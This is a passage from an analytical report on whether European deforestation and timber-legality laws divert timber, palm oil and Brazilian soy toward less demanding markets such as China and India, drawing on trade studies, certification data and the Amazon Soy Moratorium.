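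The researchers describe the effect on standards as a "collapse". A Gabonese company that sold to China could earn nothing extra from a certificate, and growing Chinese demand gave it less reason to keep its European customers. This is strong evidence that China was an undemanding market, but it does little to show that European standards pushed the timber there. By the researchers' count, the mostly rich countries of the OECD took 78 percent of tropical log imports in 1990 and only 11 percent in 2007, before either the American or the EU law applied. Europe had lost much of its furniture and wood-processing industry to cheaper competitors, and Chinese mills favored okoumé, Gabon's most common commercial tree, because it peels easily into veneer.

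Neighbouring Cameroon offers more direct evidence of illegal wood in the Asian trade. Forest Trends, an American environmental non-profit, reports in its *Cameroon Timber Legality Risk Dashboard* (2022) that about two-fifths of the country's timber exports by value went to "regulated markets" in 2019. It also reports that investigators had exposed wide-ranging illegalities in supply chains to China and Vietnam, and that concerns remained about other destinations. Its 2025 update notes that Cameroon's ports also ship wood from neighbouring countries, which makes the wood's origin harder to establish. Because nobody inspected European and Asian cargoes in the same way, these findings don't show how much less illegal wood the European ones contained.

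Some illegal timber never reaches a foreign buyer. *Illegal Logging and Related Timber Trade* (Kleinschmit, Mansourian and colleagues, 2016), a global assessment, reports that unlicensed logging by large companies had become less common in many countries, while illegal timber from forest clearance and small-scale loggers had increased. In Central Africa, chainsaw loggers supply much of the local building trade. A stricter import law in Europe, or even in China, would not affect the wood they sell at home.

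### Estimates of what the laws did

Later studies use statistics to separate the laws from everything else. Most rely on a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. In its simplest form:

*trade = A × (exporter's GDP)ᵇ × (importer's GDP)ᶜ / (distance)ᵈ*

Researchers estimate *A*, *b*, *c* and *d* from thousands of pairs of countries, then add a variable for whether the importer has adopted a legality law. If trade with that importer after adoption is lower than the model predicts, they attribute the gap to the law.

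Mathieu and Nedoncelle (2025), in *Indiscriminate Barriers*, applied a version of this model to world timber trade from 2000 to 2021. They estimated that laws such as the Lacey Act and the EU Timber Regulation reduced timber exports by about 45 percent on average, with the strongest effect on raw and lightly processed wood. The abstract of the journal version (2027) still calls the laws a significant trade barrier but no longer gives the 45 percent figure.

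A number like this can be hard to interpret, because gravity models usually measure trade with regulated buyers relative to trade with others. Suppose an exporter sells 100 units to Europe and 100 to China. If a law cuts European sales to 55 and Chinese sales stay the same, the relative fall is 45 percent and total exports fall by 45 units. If European sales instead fall to 70 and Chinese sales rise to 127, the relative fall is again about 45 percent, but total exports fall by only 3 units because nearly all the lost European trade has gone to China.

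If importers were replacing illegal timber with legal timber, exporters from countries with a high risk of illegal logging should have lost more sales than exporters from low-risk countries. Mathieu and Nedoncelle found no evidence of this. They suggest that the cost of compliance held back all suppliers. In their simulations, limiting the checks to high-risk exporters would have preserved trade while shifting purchases to lower-risk countries. But their model compares countries, so it would not detect a company sorting its own timber. If a Cameroonian company sent its legal logs to Belgium and its illegal ones to Vietnam, Cameroon's risk rating would stay the same.

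A 2023 study by Apeti and N'doua reached a more favourable conclusion. It covered American, EU, Australian and South Korean rules between 1995 and 2019 and found that they reduced trade in illegal timber but imposed substantial costs on exporters, according to Caravaggio and Conigliani's *Gravity model of timber trade from Latin America* (2026).

*Effect of the Timber Legality Requirement System on Lumber Trade* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2023) compared the change in the EU's lumber imports after its timber legality law with the change in other countries' imports. Two of the paper's methods imply that the EU imported 24 to 36 percent less hardwood lumber and 15 to 27 percent less softwood lumber than it would have without the law. A third method gave an effect close to zero for both.

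When applied to American imports, the same two methods imply that the Lacey Act cut softwood imports by 47 to 61 percent but had no clear effect on hardwood lumber, which includes the tropical species that worried Congress. Softwood comes mainly from northern forests, and American builders use it to frame houses, so the collapse in house-building that coincided with the law is a likelier explanation for the drop. The EU estimates could contain a similar error, since Europe's economy was also weak when its regulation began.

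Prices can help show whether a law or a construction slump reduced imports, because a slump lowers the price of wood while a law that restricts supply raises it. Rougieux and Jonsson (2021), in *Impacts of the FLEGT action plan and the EU timber regulation*, looked for sudden shifts in EU import prices and quantities after the regulation took effect. They found that prices of tropical hardwood lumber rose and quantities fell, according to the summary in Khanal, Zhang and Prestemon (2024), *A gravity model analysis of trade regulations on wood products exports*. Prestemon had found the same combination in 2015 for American imports of tropical hardwood from countries suspected of illegal logging. This is probably the best evidence that the laws reduced supply to the demanding markets, but it doesn't show where the missing wood went.

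Khanal and colleagues examined exports from Cameroon, Ghana and the Republic of Congo between 1997 and 2018. The EU partnership agreements were associated with lower log exports from all three countries, and with lower sawnwood and panel exports from Ghana and the Republic of Congo. The Lacey Act had mixed effects. The agreements' effect on log exports is hard to separate from the effect of the producing countries' own policies, because African governments were trying to keep logs for local mills.

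More recently, EU imports of tropical logs fell by more than 60 percent, to 37,000 tonnes, according to Wood Central's *Europe's Tropical Timber Imports Sink to Decades Low*, a trade-press report that followed the first postponement of the EUDR. The International Tropical Timber Organization attributed the drop mainly to Central African limits on log exports, though the import figure alone could be mistaken for an effect of European rules.

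### Logs that return as plywood

Import figures also don't show where some wood is finally used. A Gabonese log that enters China may leave as plywood and end up in a French kitchen cupboard. China exported enough okoumé plywood to Europe that the EU imposed anti-dumping duties on it. Kaplinsky and colleagues put China's share of world furniture exports at 2.7 percent in 1992 and 24.7 percent in 2008. Part of the shift in log imports from Europe to Asia therefore happened because manufacturing moved, and the final customers for that wood were still European and American.

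When a country with less demanding rules re-exports timber to a stricter market, the stricter market's rules can in effect apply there too. An EU importer of Chinese plywood must investigate where the trees grew, so the Chinese mill has to ask its African supplier. Guan and Gong (2015) found that seven government regulations against illegal logging were associated with lower Chinese trade in logs but higher trade in furniture and wood-based panels. Illegal wood can also be re-exported, as when the Russian oak in the Lumber Liquidators case reached American homes as Chinese flooring.

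A mill can also sort the logs it buys. Suppose a Chinese mill buys 1,000 cubic metres of logs, and 400 come with good evidence of legal harvest. If its Western orders need 300, the mill can fill them with documented logs and turn the rest into panels for Chinese builders. The mill needs no new supplier, and the Western importer can pass an honest inspection. Most of the output has no Western buyer anyway. Masiero and colleagues cite an estimate that China keeps about 83 percent of its plywood for domestic use.

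Some goods did not require even this effort because they were not on the list of regulated products. The EU Timber Regulation did not cover wooden chairs, for example, so a factory could use undocumented wood for chairs and documented wood for tables. The EUDR covers both.

### China's Forest Law

China could close much of this outlet by applying its own legality rule to imports. It revised its Forest Law in December 2019, with effect from July 2020. Article 65 requires timber businesses to record the materials and products that enter and leave their stores, and forbids anyone to buy, process or transport wood they know was illegally logged. Forestry authorities can confiscate the wood and fine offenders up to three times its price.

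The clause may not apply to foreign timber. *Boosting Intra African Trade* notes that the law does not clearly specify whether it covers imports, although China is the largest importer of African timber. Chinese authorities and industry bodies regularly advise forestry companies working abroad to comply with the law, but such advice is much weaker than border checks.

Even if the clause does cover imports, its knowledge requirement makes it much easier to satisfy than the European rules. A county forestry office would have to show that a mill knew how a logger in Cameroon had cut the trees. A mill that never asked would therefore be hard to convict, whereas in Europe failing to ask is itself an offence.

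Once the EUDR applies, a Chinese mill whose African suppliers can't provide plot coordinates could fill its European orders with plantation poplar from China and use the African logs for Chinese customers.

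## Palm oil: certified supply for Europe and weak demand in India and China

A split market is easier to see in palm oil than in timber, because RSPO members report how much certified oil they produce and buy. European food and household-goods companies now buy almost only certified oil, while Indian importers buy hardly any. Growers produce far more certified oil than buyers want.

### Where certified oil goes

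Certified plantations produced 16.2 million tonnes of palm oil in 2024, or 20.1 percent of world output, according to RSPO. The share has changed slowly. Dialogue Earth's *Certification makes palm oil pricier, so why aren't producers benefiting from it?* put it at around 19 percent from 2014 onwards, using figures RSPO published at the time. RSPO's later presentation, *Predicting the Unpredictable*, used adjusted data and showed it rising from 15 percent in 2016 to 20 percent in 2023. RSPO (2026) gives 20 percent for 2025. Its press release says 16.2 million tonnes of certified oil were sold that year, but this matches the production figure for 2024 and probably also refers to production.

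Much less oil is sold as certified. In 2023, growers sold 66 percent of their certified output under the RSPO's name, as oil or as credits, up from 58 percent in 2016. Some of that oil lost its certified status later in the supply chain. In 2024, the world consumed 10.1 million tonnes of certified oil, or 13.1 percent of all palm oil consumed.

Some of the remainder did earn a reward, because many growers hold a second certificate from International Sustainability and Carbon Certification (ISCC), a biofuel scheme, and sell ISCC-certified oil to European biodiesel makers. RSPO's *Updated CSPO and CSPKO production and sales data* once estimated that about a quarter of certified output went to other schemes. Those sales have since declined, and growers still sell considerable volumes of certified oil as ordinary oil, so Indian households may be cooking with it unknowingly.

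The table compares the three largest importers. The 2016 figures come from Schleifer and Sun's *Emerging markets and private governance* (2018), and the 2022/23 figures come from Ostfeld and Reiner's *Seeing the forest through the palms*. The Indian share comes from *Global Palm Oil Outlook 2025* by IDH, a Dutch foundation that works with companies on commodity supply chains.

| Importer | Imports in 2016 (million tonnes) | Imports in 2022/23 (million tonnes) | Latest certified share of consumption |
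|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.0 | 10.0 | about 5% |
| China | 5.1 | 6.2 | 11.7% |
| EU | 6.6 | 4.7 | over 90% (all Europe, excluding biofuels) |

Western Europe was the leading consumer of Southeast Asian palm oil from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Spencer and Meulensteen point out in *A new role for Europe in sustainable palm oil?* that it now consumes less than 5 percent of world supply. IDH estimates that EU consumption fell by about 44 percent between 2019/20 and 2024/25. Much of this fall came from avoiding palm oil rather than switching to certified oil, since biofuels had taken about 65 percent of EU palm oil imports before the EU began phasing out that use. Over the same five years, Indonesia's consumption, already several times Europe's, grew by about 39 percent. The Indonesian government requires fuel companies to blend palm oil into diesel, so this growth would probably have happened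 even if Europe had kept buying.

Europe's 90 percent also overstates how much of its oil comes from certified plantations, because the RSPO counts credits and mass-balance purchases. Once the EUDR applies, European buyers will need oil that is physically separate from non-compliant oil. Exporters will have to direct particular tanks of oil to Europe, so the law will cause more sorting than the voluntary scheme did.

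### More certified oil than buyers want

The premium for certified palm oil is small, as expected when certified supply is 60 percent above certified demand. Dialogue Earth cites 2019 research by Proforest, a British organisation, and WWF's Indonesian branch. The research found that buyers paid an extra $2.50 to $3.50 a tonne for credits, $6 to $17 for mass-balance oil and $25 to $30 for segregated or identity-preserved oil. It also found that complying with the RSPO usually costs growers more than the premium they receive.

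Growers have other reasons to get certified. Some Western companies won't order from uncertified growers, so growers pay for certification to compete for these orders, but many never get them or later lose them. Robert Hii, who runs the website CSPO Watch, told Dialogue Earth that some large listed companies accept the loss because a scandal could hurt their share price.

By contrast, manufacturers have wanted more certified palm kernel oil, which is pressed from the seed and used in soap and cosmetics, than the supply chain could deliver since 2019. In response, 57 more crushing plants obtained certificates between December 2019 and December 2023. But a newly certified plant can process kernels from plantations that were already certified and used to sell those kernels as ordinary ones, so the extra certified oil didn't require any grower to farm differently.

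Smallholders are the most likely to lose access to the demanding market. IDH estimates that they produce 35 to 40 percent of the world's palm oil but only about 8 percent of the RSPO-certified supply. Many lack land documents, plot coordinates or a direct link to a mill. Spencer and Meulensteen describe a trader who offered a European customer EUDR-compliant oil from smallholders. The customer refused it because plantation oil was slightly cheaper. The smallholders' oil presumably went to a less demanding buyer, so some of the oil that Europe turns away is not linked to deforestation.

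### Why India and China ask for so little

The RSPO was counting on Asian buyers to absorb the surplus. It aimed to certify 30 percent of India's palm oil imports and 10 percent of China's by 2020. By 2019, certified oil made up only 3 percent of India's consumption and 4 percent of China's. Schleifer (2016) had argued in *Private Governance Undermined* that the scheme was built for trade between poor producers and rich consumers, where campaigners could pressure big brands, and that this pressure was weakening as trade between developing countries grew.

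India has few brands to put pressure on. Drawing on more than 50 interviews and conversations, Schleifer and Sun report that about 90 percent of the palm oil India imported went into food, mostly as cooking oil. About 89 percent of that edible oil was sold loose and unbranded, often at street markets and small family shops. Many of the customers are poor. Certified oil cost $30 to $50 a tonne more, which would add 3 to 9 percent to the crude palm oil prices Dialogue Earth gives for a five-year period ($530 to $1,000 a tonne). The extra cost matters much less to a shampoo maker. A financial analyst told Dialogue Earth that Procter & Gamble could pay for a best-in-class palm oil policy by raising the price of Head & Shoulders by 0.12 percent.

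Indian importers can also replace palm oil with soybean oil. Palm Oil Magazine's *CPOPC* (2025) describes a market in which buyers switch between the two over minimal price differences. An importer who paid extra for certified palm oil would have to compete with sellers of both uncertified palm oil and soybean oil.

The Indian government has paid more attention to the price and origin of cooking oil than to forests abroad. It has subsidised oil palm planting at home to reduce imports, and it regards private sustainability standards mainly as trade barriers. On 30 May 2025 it cut the import duty on crude palm oil from 20 to 10 percent and left the duty on refined oil at 35.75 percent. Palm oil imports from June to September were 27 percent higher than a year earlier. The duty is the same for certified and uncertified oil, but it favours crude oil, which Indian companies refine themselves and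 which can reach India without passing through an Indonesian or Malaysian refinery whose owner checks suppliers.

Campaigners have had little success in changing this. Greenpeace India published a report on palm oil and Indonesian forests in 2012, but few local groups took up the cause, and in 2015 the government froze Greenpeace India's assets. The main trade body, the Solvent Extractors' Association of India, argued that Indians who struggle to afford food would not pay more for certified oil. It suggested that Indonesia and Malaysia make certified oil cheaper by cutting their export taxes on it.

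As in India, shoppers in China knew little about palm oil, and foreign customers could not put pressure on processors because most of the oil stayed in the country. Campaigning was even harder than in India. But about three-quarters of imported palm oil went into processed foods such as instant noodles and ice cream, most of them branded. Mars and Walmart extended their global sourcing policies to China, and a chamber of commerce supervised by the Ministry of Commerce worked with the RSPO to recruit Chinese companies. Schleifer and Sun concluded that China was the more promising market, although the RSPO had set a lower target for it.

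Later figures support them. China consumed roughly 50,000 tonnes of certified oil a year in the mid-2010s and about 550,000 in 2024. Certified oil's share of Chinese consumption rose from 4 percent to 11.7 percent, partly because total consumption fell, by about 31 percent between 2019/20 and 2024/25 according to IDH. That fall alone would have lifted the share to just under 6 percent, so most of the rise came from larger purchases of certified oil. The reason China moved ahead is less clear. Schleifer and Sun compared eight conditions in two countries, and several favoured China at once, so their study can't separate the influence of brands from that of the government.

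### Refiners that apply one rule to every customer

Certification lets a refiner sell certified palm oil alongside ordinary oil. Most large refiners have also adopted "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" (NDPE) policies since the Singapore-based trader Wilmar did so in 2013. A refiner with an NDPE policy promises not to buy from growers who clear valuable forest, plant on peat or abuse workers and local communities. The promise covers the whole company, so the refiner should reject oil from a mill that such growers supply, even if the customer is an Indian wholesaler who doesn't know about the policy.

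NDPE policies could therefore protect forests that certification doesn't reach. RSPO members produced only 39 percent of the world's palm oil in 2024. A grower outside the RSPO can clear forest without breaking its rules and sell the oil as uncertified, but an NDPE refiner should refuse to buy it. Chain Reaction Research found that refiners with NDPE policies controlled 74 percent of refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia in 2017 and 83 percent in April 2020.

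The other 17 percent of refining capacity may still be enough to absorb the oil that NDPE refiners refuse. Suppose growers produce 100 units of oil and 8 of them come from newly cleared land. If refiners outside the policies can process 17 units, they can take all 8 and still have room for ordinary oil. They may not pay less for the rejected oil, because they need supply to fill their plants. If their capacity fell to 5 units, growers would have to compete for it or find a mill owner willing to export the crude oil directly. Policies that cover 83 percent of capacity may therefore stop less than 83 percent of the clearing.

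The rule is also difficult to apply. A refinery may buy from hundreds of mills, and IDH reports that mills get 20 to 60 percent of their fruit from independent smallholders. Klocker Larsen, Gardner and colleagues (2018) interviewed companies and others along the supply chains from Riau, an Indonesian province, and found that they had serious trouble putting NDPE policies into practice. A refiner that can't trace fruit back to the farm may keep buying from newly cleared land without knowing it.

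### What certification changed on plantations

The share of palm oil that is certified doesn't measure whether growers cleared less forest to get the certificate. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2018) used satellite data for 2001 to 2015 to compare certified plantations with uncertified ones and estimate how much forest the certified plantations would have lost without certification. Certification reduced the annual rate of forest loss by one-third, from 9.8 percent to 6.6 percent, but had no detectable effect on fires or on forest loss in peatlands.

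The one-third reduction applied to very little forest, because most certified plantations had lost nearly all of theirs before they received a certificate. By 2015, they held less than 1 percent of the forest left inside Indonesia's oil palm plantations, so slowing their annual loss by 3.2 percentage points saved at most about 0.03 percent of that forest each year. Companies had mostly certified the plantations where they had least to change, as the sorting argument predicts.

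The RSPO has tightened its standard since then. Its 2013 criteria protected primary forest and areas of high conservation value, and the 2018 version also protects forest that stores a lot of carbon. The effect on newly certified plantations could therefore be larger today.

Comparisons between certified and uncertified plantations can also misjudge how certification affects a country's forest as a whole. They overstate the benefit if protecting forest on certified land leads other growers to clear more uncertified land, because the gap between the two widens even though the country has saved no forest. They understate it if neighbours copy the certified plantation, which narrows the gap.

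### Why Europe's link to deforestation fell by 91 percent

Trase's *EU's deforestation footprint highlights need for EUDR* estimates how much forest clearing is associated with the goods the EU imports. For palm oil, the estimate fell 91 percent, from about 97,300 hectares in 2014 to 8,800 in 2023. Trase, which maps commodity supply chains, attributes this to much less clearing for palm oil in Indonesia and to a significant drop in EU imports as biofuel makers stopped using palm oil.

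Lower clearing per tonne seems to account for most of the change. EU imports fell by about 30 percent between 2016 and 2022/23. That alone would have reduced the 2016 deforestation figure of 78,600 hectares to about 55,000, but the actual figure for 2023 was less than a sixth of that. The import and deforestation figures cover slightly different periods, so the calculation is rough, but the gap is too wide for the mismatch to change the conclusion.

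European buyers were not responsible for all of the fall in forest clearing per tonne. Spencer and Meulensteen attribute lower deforestation to pressure from international buyers and stricter enforcement of forest law by Indonesia and Malaysia. Low palm oil prices for much of the 2010s also gave companies less reason to plant. Any of these would also have reduced the deforestation linked to Indian and Chinese imports.

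Sorting could also have contributed, if exporters had sent Europe oil from their oldest plantations. Europe's exposure would fall whether exporters sorted their oil or clearing really declined, so a better test would be to compare deforestation per tonne of oil sent to Europe with the same figure for India and China. If exporters had relied on sorting alone, the Asian figures would have risen as the European one fell. Clearing for palm oil in Indonesia dropped steeply, so at least some of Europe's improvement was real.

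### Palm oil that enters Europe as waste

Europe's figures may also look better than they should because the EU regulates products by customs code. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, found in *The Palm Oil Black Box* that EU imports had shifted from raw palm oil towards wastes and residues for biofuel. These include palm oil mill effluent, the liquid left over when mills press the fruit, and palm fatty acid distillate, a by-product of refining. The EU's renewable energy rules encourage the shift because some of these products escape the sustainability criteria and count double towards fuel targets. The EUDR does not cover biodiesel made from palm oil, or many of the residues used to make it. The European Commission's new product list would add some derivatives, but EIA says the Commission's proposals still left others out.

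Genuine mill waste does little to encourage deforestation, because growers plant for the oil. The problem arises when exporters ship the oil itself under the waste code. On 10 February 2026 Indonesia's Attorney General's Office named 11 people, three of them public servants, and 12 companies as suspects in such a scheme, according to EIA's *Green fuel compromised by dirty trade*. Investigators allege that the exporters declared crude palm oil as mill effluent or other derivatives between 2022 and 2024, and that officials took bribes to let the shipments through. Critics had already doubted that mills could produce as much effluent as the world was consuming. About 29 percent of Indonesia's effluent exports from 2022 to 2024 went to the EU for biofuel, and one of the suspected companies held an ISCC certificate.

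If the allegations are true, this was fraud rather than sorting, and some palm oil of unknown origin went the opposite way from diversion. It entered a demanding market under a false name, when it could have been sold honestly to a buyer who didn't ask where it came from. The EUDR can't have been the motive, since it didn't yet apply. Exporters could gain from the EU's biofuel incentives, and EIA suspects that some traders use different codes to avoid duties and taxes. But the same mislabelling would work against the EUDR wherever an unregulated product closely resembles a regulated one.

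### Predictions of two separate markets

Alain Rival, Southeast Asia director of the French agricultural research centre CIRAD, expects the split to deepen. *EU sustainability curbs risk diverting palm oil exports* (New Straits Times, 2025) reports his warning of a dual trading system, with certified oil going to premium markets and uncertified oil to countries without strict conditions. Rival argued that if European rules are too strict and expensive, the industry will turn to buyers such as China and India. He put the cost of RSPO certification at €50 to €70 a hectare, a heavy burden for smallholders with thin margins. IDH also sees a risk of separate regulated and conventional markets.

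Recent trade figures only partly support these forecasts. Indonesia's palm oil exports rose 15 percent in the first eight months of 2025, with notable growth in sales to Russia, Malaysia and Bangladesh, according to Palm Oil Magazine's *Indonesia’s Palm Oil Industry Shows Strong Performance in 2025* (2025). Sales to the EU fell, as Rival would expect, but so did sales to India, which was expected to be one of the easy alternatives.

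## Soy: separate supply regions for Europe and Asia, and the end of a shared rule

Brazil's soy trade served two kinds of customer long before the EU adopted its deforestation law. Dutch and Danish buyers got most of their soy from long-farmed districts, while a much larger share of China's came from places where farmers were still clearing land. But for nearly twenty years the big traders also followed the same rule in the Amazon for every customer, until most of them abandoned it in January 2026.

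### Who buys Brazil's soy

China buys most of the soy that Brazil exports, but its share depends on the year and on whether the total includes soybean meal, the crushed product used in animal feed. In 2021 Brazil exported 86.6 million tonnes of beans and 18.9 million tonnes of meal, according to Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor. China took 60 million tonnes, or 57 percent of beans and meal combined. The Netherlands, Spain, France and Germany together took 11.7 million tonnes, or 11 percent.

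In 2025 China bought more than 85 million of the 108 million tonnes of soybeans that Brazil exported, or about 79 percent, according to Dialogue Earth's *Could end of soy pact lead to Amazon deforestation surge?* China's share of beans and meal together was about 67 percent, if Brazil exported as much meal as in 2021 and China bought none of it. The EU is the second-largest market, but it can't have taken much more than a fifth of the beans, because all the buyers outside China shared the other 23 million tonnes.

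The 70 percent figure in DW's *Brazil's soy giants clear way for deforestation* (2026) is Brazil's share of China's soy imports, not China's share of Brazil's exports. The two countries depend on each other. One Brazilian industry representative told Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor that China was in no position to ask too much of Brazil because it needed the food.

Few buyers ask for certified soy. RTRS certification covered less than 4 percent of Brazil's soy cropland in 2022. Dutch buyers made 21 percent of global purchases of RTRS-certified soy that year, and Chinese buyers made 0.02 percent. A manager at a large trading company in Brazil saw no reason to bother with certification if customers weren't asking for it.

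### Estimates of the deforestation behind each country's soy

Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor drew on more than 120 interviews in Brazil and 32 in France, Germany and Belgium between 2017 and 2022. Many of the traders and industry representatives they quote were relaxed about serving different buyers differently. "If they want blue soy, we will give them blue soy," said a senior manager whose company sold to Europe.

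Interviews can show what traders are willing to do but not where the soy went, so the study also used data from Trase, which links each importing country to the Brazilian municipalities that supplied it. Trase estimates how much native vegetation in each municipality became soy fields within five years, and attributes the loss to buyers according to how much soy they bought there. The table gives this "deforestation exposure" for 2020 and each country's share of the world's RTRS-certified purchases.

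| Buyer | Brazilian soy bought (million tonnes) | Exposure (hectares per 100,000 tonnes) | Share of RTRS-certified purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 53.2 | 445 | 0.0% |
| Spain | 2.6 | 334 | 1.7% |
| France | 2.0 | 258 | 3.6% |
| Thailand | 4.1 | 253 | 0.1% |
| Germany | 1.5 | 201 | 7.9% |
| Netherlands | 4.0 | 117 | 23.9% |
| Denmark | 0.2 | 79 | 13.0% (all Scandinavia) |

Brazil's own consumers were a large undemanding market too. They used 23.9 million tonnes, with an exposure of 395 hectares per 100,000 tonnes.

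Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor conclude that Brazil's soy sector had practised supply chain divergence for years. The European figures fit this conclusion, since the countries that bought the most certified soy had the lowest exposure. Thailand fits less well, because it bought almost no certified soy, yet its exposure was well below Spain's and slightly below France's. Something other than buyers' standards must also affect exposure, perhaps which traders and ports serve each country.

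The indicator is calculated by municipality, so it can't show whether buyers use different farms within the same one. Suppose a municipality grows 100,000 tonnes of soy and has 400 hectares of newly cleared fields. A Dutch firm buys 50,000 tonnes, all from old farms, and a Chinese firm buys the rest. Trase would attribute 200 hectares to each, although the Dutch firm's soy involved no clearing. Real differences between buyers could therefore be larger than the table suggests. The indicator also counts savanna clearing, much of which would not break the EUDR. And a single year's figures can't show whether any soy changed destination because of European demand.

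Judging by these figures, Brazil appears to have far more compliant soy than Europe needs. Brazilian farms typically harvest a little over three tonnes per hectare, so 100,000 tonnes need about 30,000 hectares. China's 445 hectares would be about 1.5 percent of that area, which means that even the soy that goes to China comes overwhelmingly from older fields.

Sorting soy for Europe would also be hard to notice in China's figures. Suppose the five EU countries in the table had lowered their exposure to Denmark's level by swapping soy with Chinese buyers. Together they would have shed about 13,600 hectares, and their exposure would have fallen by more than 60 percent. China's exposure would have risen only from 445 to 471, because China buys so much more soy.

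### A joint venture on the frontier

A trading group can also separate its supply by setting up another company. Bastos Lima and Schilling-Vacaflor describe ALZ Grãos, a joint venture between Brazil's Amaggi, the multinational Louis Dreyfus and Japan's Zen-Noh. ALZ buys soy in Matopiba, a farming frontier in the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the Amazon. In the Trase data, ALZ's exposure was 392 hectares per 100,000 tonnes, and all of its soy went to Asia.

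The figures for two of its parents were very different. Amaggi, which works mainly in the older farming areas of Mato Grosso, had an exposure of 24 hectares per 100,000 tonnes. It owns Denofa, a Norwegian importer that supplies the demanding Nordic markets. Louis Dreyfus, which bought mostly from long-established farms in southern Brazil, had an exposure of 0.54. Both had promised to end deforestation in their supply chains by set dates, while ALZ had made only a vague pledge to collaborate on sustainability.

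Counting a joint venture separately can make its owners' figures look better than they are. Suppose a company exports 900,000 tonnes in its own name at 24 hectares per 100,000 tonnes, and its share of a joint venture's exports is another 100,000 tonnes at 392. Its true average is about 61, but a European customer who looks only at the company's own exports will see 24.

The case shows that one group of owners can serve the two markets from different regions, but not that they created ALZ for this purpose. ALZ had a Japanese partner, which gave it an obvious reason to sell to Asia anyway. Its exposure was also slightly below the average for all of China's Brazilian soy, so it was not an unusual supplier.

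### A rule that applied to every customer

Amaggi and Louis Dreyfus could not have run a similar business in the Amazon without violating the Amazon Soy Moratorium, which both had joined. Traders made this voluntary pact in 2006 after a Greenpeace campaign threatened them with boycotts. Members agreed not to buy or finance soy grown on Amazon land deforested after July 2008, even if the clearing was legal. The pact was much stricter than Brazilian law, which lets Amazon landowners clear up to a fifth of their property.

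The pact restricted what its members bought, no matter who their customers were. The NDPE policies of palm oil refiners work the same way, but the EUDR does not. Members included COFCO, a Chinese state-owned company.

*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, *Science*, July 2026) credits much of the pact's success to its shared monitoring. The whole industry used one system, which checked individual properties against satellite images every year, so companies didn't each need their own costly tracing system. The paper recommends that any successor also apply to whole properties, because otherwise a farmer can sell the crop from an old field to a strict buyer and the crop from a new one to somebody else.

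Members of the pact bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy. The buyers of the other 10 percent could take all the soy grown in violation of the rule, which Dialogue Earth puts at 3.4 percent of Amazon production, but they could not have taken much more. Soy fields in the Brazilian Amazon have grown by 7.3 million hectares since 2008, according to DW. If a third of the new fields had replaced forest, as happened before the pact, roughly a quarter of the region's soy would now violate the rule. A farmer thinking of clearing forest for soy therefore had to expect heavy competition to sell it outside the pact.

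### What the moratorium did for forests

Before the moratorium, nearly a third of new soy fields in the Amazon directly replaced forest. By 2013 that share had fallen to 1 percent, according to Mongabay's *Cargill weakens Amazon no-deforestation vow, raising concerns about wider backslide*. The area planted with soy kept growing because farmers could use between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of land cleared before the cutoff date.

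The drop overstates the benefit to forests if soy farmers bought old pasture and ranchers cleared forest to replace it. Luciana Gatti, a researcher at Brazil's space research institute, told Dialogue Earth that the pact changed how deforestation happened without stopping it. She said landowners cleared forest for cattle and later converted the pasture to soy. The fixed cutoff date should have kept that soy out of members' supply chains, however long the cattle had grazed there. But a landowner who expected the pact to end one day could clear forest, graze cattle on the land and plant soy once the pact was gone.

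A better measure of the pact's effect is total deforestation in places where farmers might have planted soy, whatever they used the land for. Heilmayr and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the pact had reduced this deforestation by 35 percent, or 1.8 million hectares, in its first ten years. The total includes forest spared outside soy farms, because land that could never supply the main traders was worth less to speculators. Rausch and colleagues, two of whom worked on that estimate, accept that some of the pressure to clear land may have moved to other regions, such as the Cerrado.

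Greenpeace gives a much larger figure, a 69 percent fall in deforestation in monitored areas between 2009 and 2022. That figure also reflects other changes in those years, such as stricter law enforcement. Aprosoja, the soy growers' association, promoted a study that concluded the pact had not reduced deforestation. Barros (2026), in *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF*, reports that academics and environmentalists dispute the study.

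The moratorium apparently worked without a price premium. Rausch and colleagues compared soy markets under the pact with nearby markets outside it and found no systematic difference in the prices farmers received. That undercuts the growers' complaint that the pact lowered their prices. It also means the pact protected forests by denying some farmers their best customers rather than by paying others more.

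### Why the Cerrado stayed outside

The moratorium never covered the Cerrado, where most of Brazil's soy expansion takes place. The campaign behind it was about the rainforest, and buyers have always cared less about savanna. Mongabay reported that even in 2024, only 23 percent of the companies that the campaign group Global Canopy assessed for soy had commitments covering savannas, grasslands and other non-forest land.

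A similar rule would also have cost farmers and traders much more in the Cerrado. Brazilian law requires landowners in most of the region to preserve only 20 to 35 percent of their land, compared with 80 percent in Amazon forest, so a ban on new clearing would stop farmers from planting far more land that they may legally clear. Amaggi and Louis Dreyfus could therefore belong to the moratorium while owning shares in ALZ.

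### The tax law and the cartel case

In 2024 the state of Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy producer, passed Law 12.709 against commitments like the moratorium. The law denies tax incentives and public land to agricultural companies whose buying policies seek to avoid goods from recently deforested areas, according to the plaintiffs' description in STF's *ADI 7774 MC / MT* (2025), a Brazilian Supreme Court order. Rondônia and other soy states passed similar laws.

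These laws can make keeping two standards cheaper than adopting one. In the earlier example, a company owned all 100 units of soy and the demanding buyers wanted 90. Converting everything to the stricter standard was $60 cheaper than keeping two streams. If the state withdraws a $100 tax break from companies that refuse non-compliant soy, keeping two streams becomes cheaper. A trader that buys from every legal farm and sets some soy aside for Europe turns no farmer away, so it is presumably at less risk from such a law.

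The Supreme Court suspended the Mato Grosso law in December 2024. In April 2025 Justice Flávio Dino, who was handling the case, restored its clause on tax incentives, effective 1 January 2026 (Fachin 2025, *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*).

Meanwhile, the competition authority CADE was investigating whether the traders had acted as a cartel. Shared monitoring and a common blacklist made the pact effective, but also meant competitors were agreeing on whom to buy from. In August 2025 CADE's investigators ordered members to stop collecting and sharing commercial information for the pact. CADE (2025) upheld the order on 30 September and set it to take effect on 1 January 2026. In November the Supreme Court suspended all cases about the moratorium nationwide. This put CADE's order on hold, but the tax clause still took effect in January.

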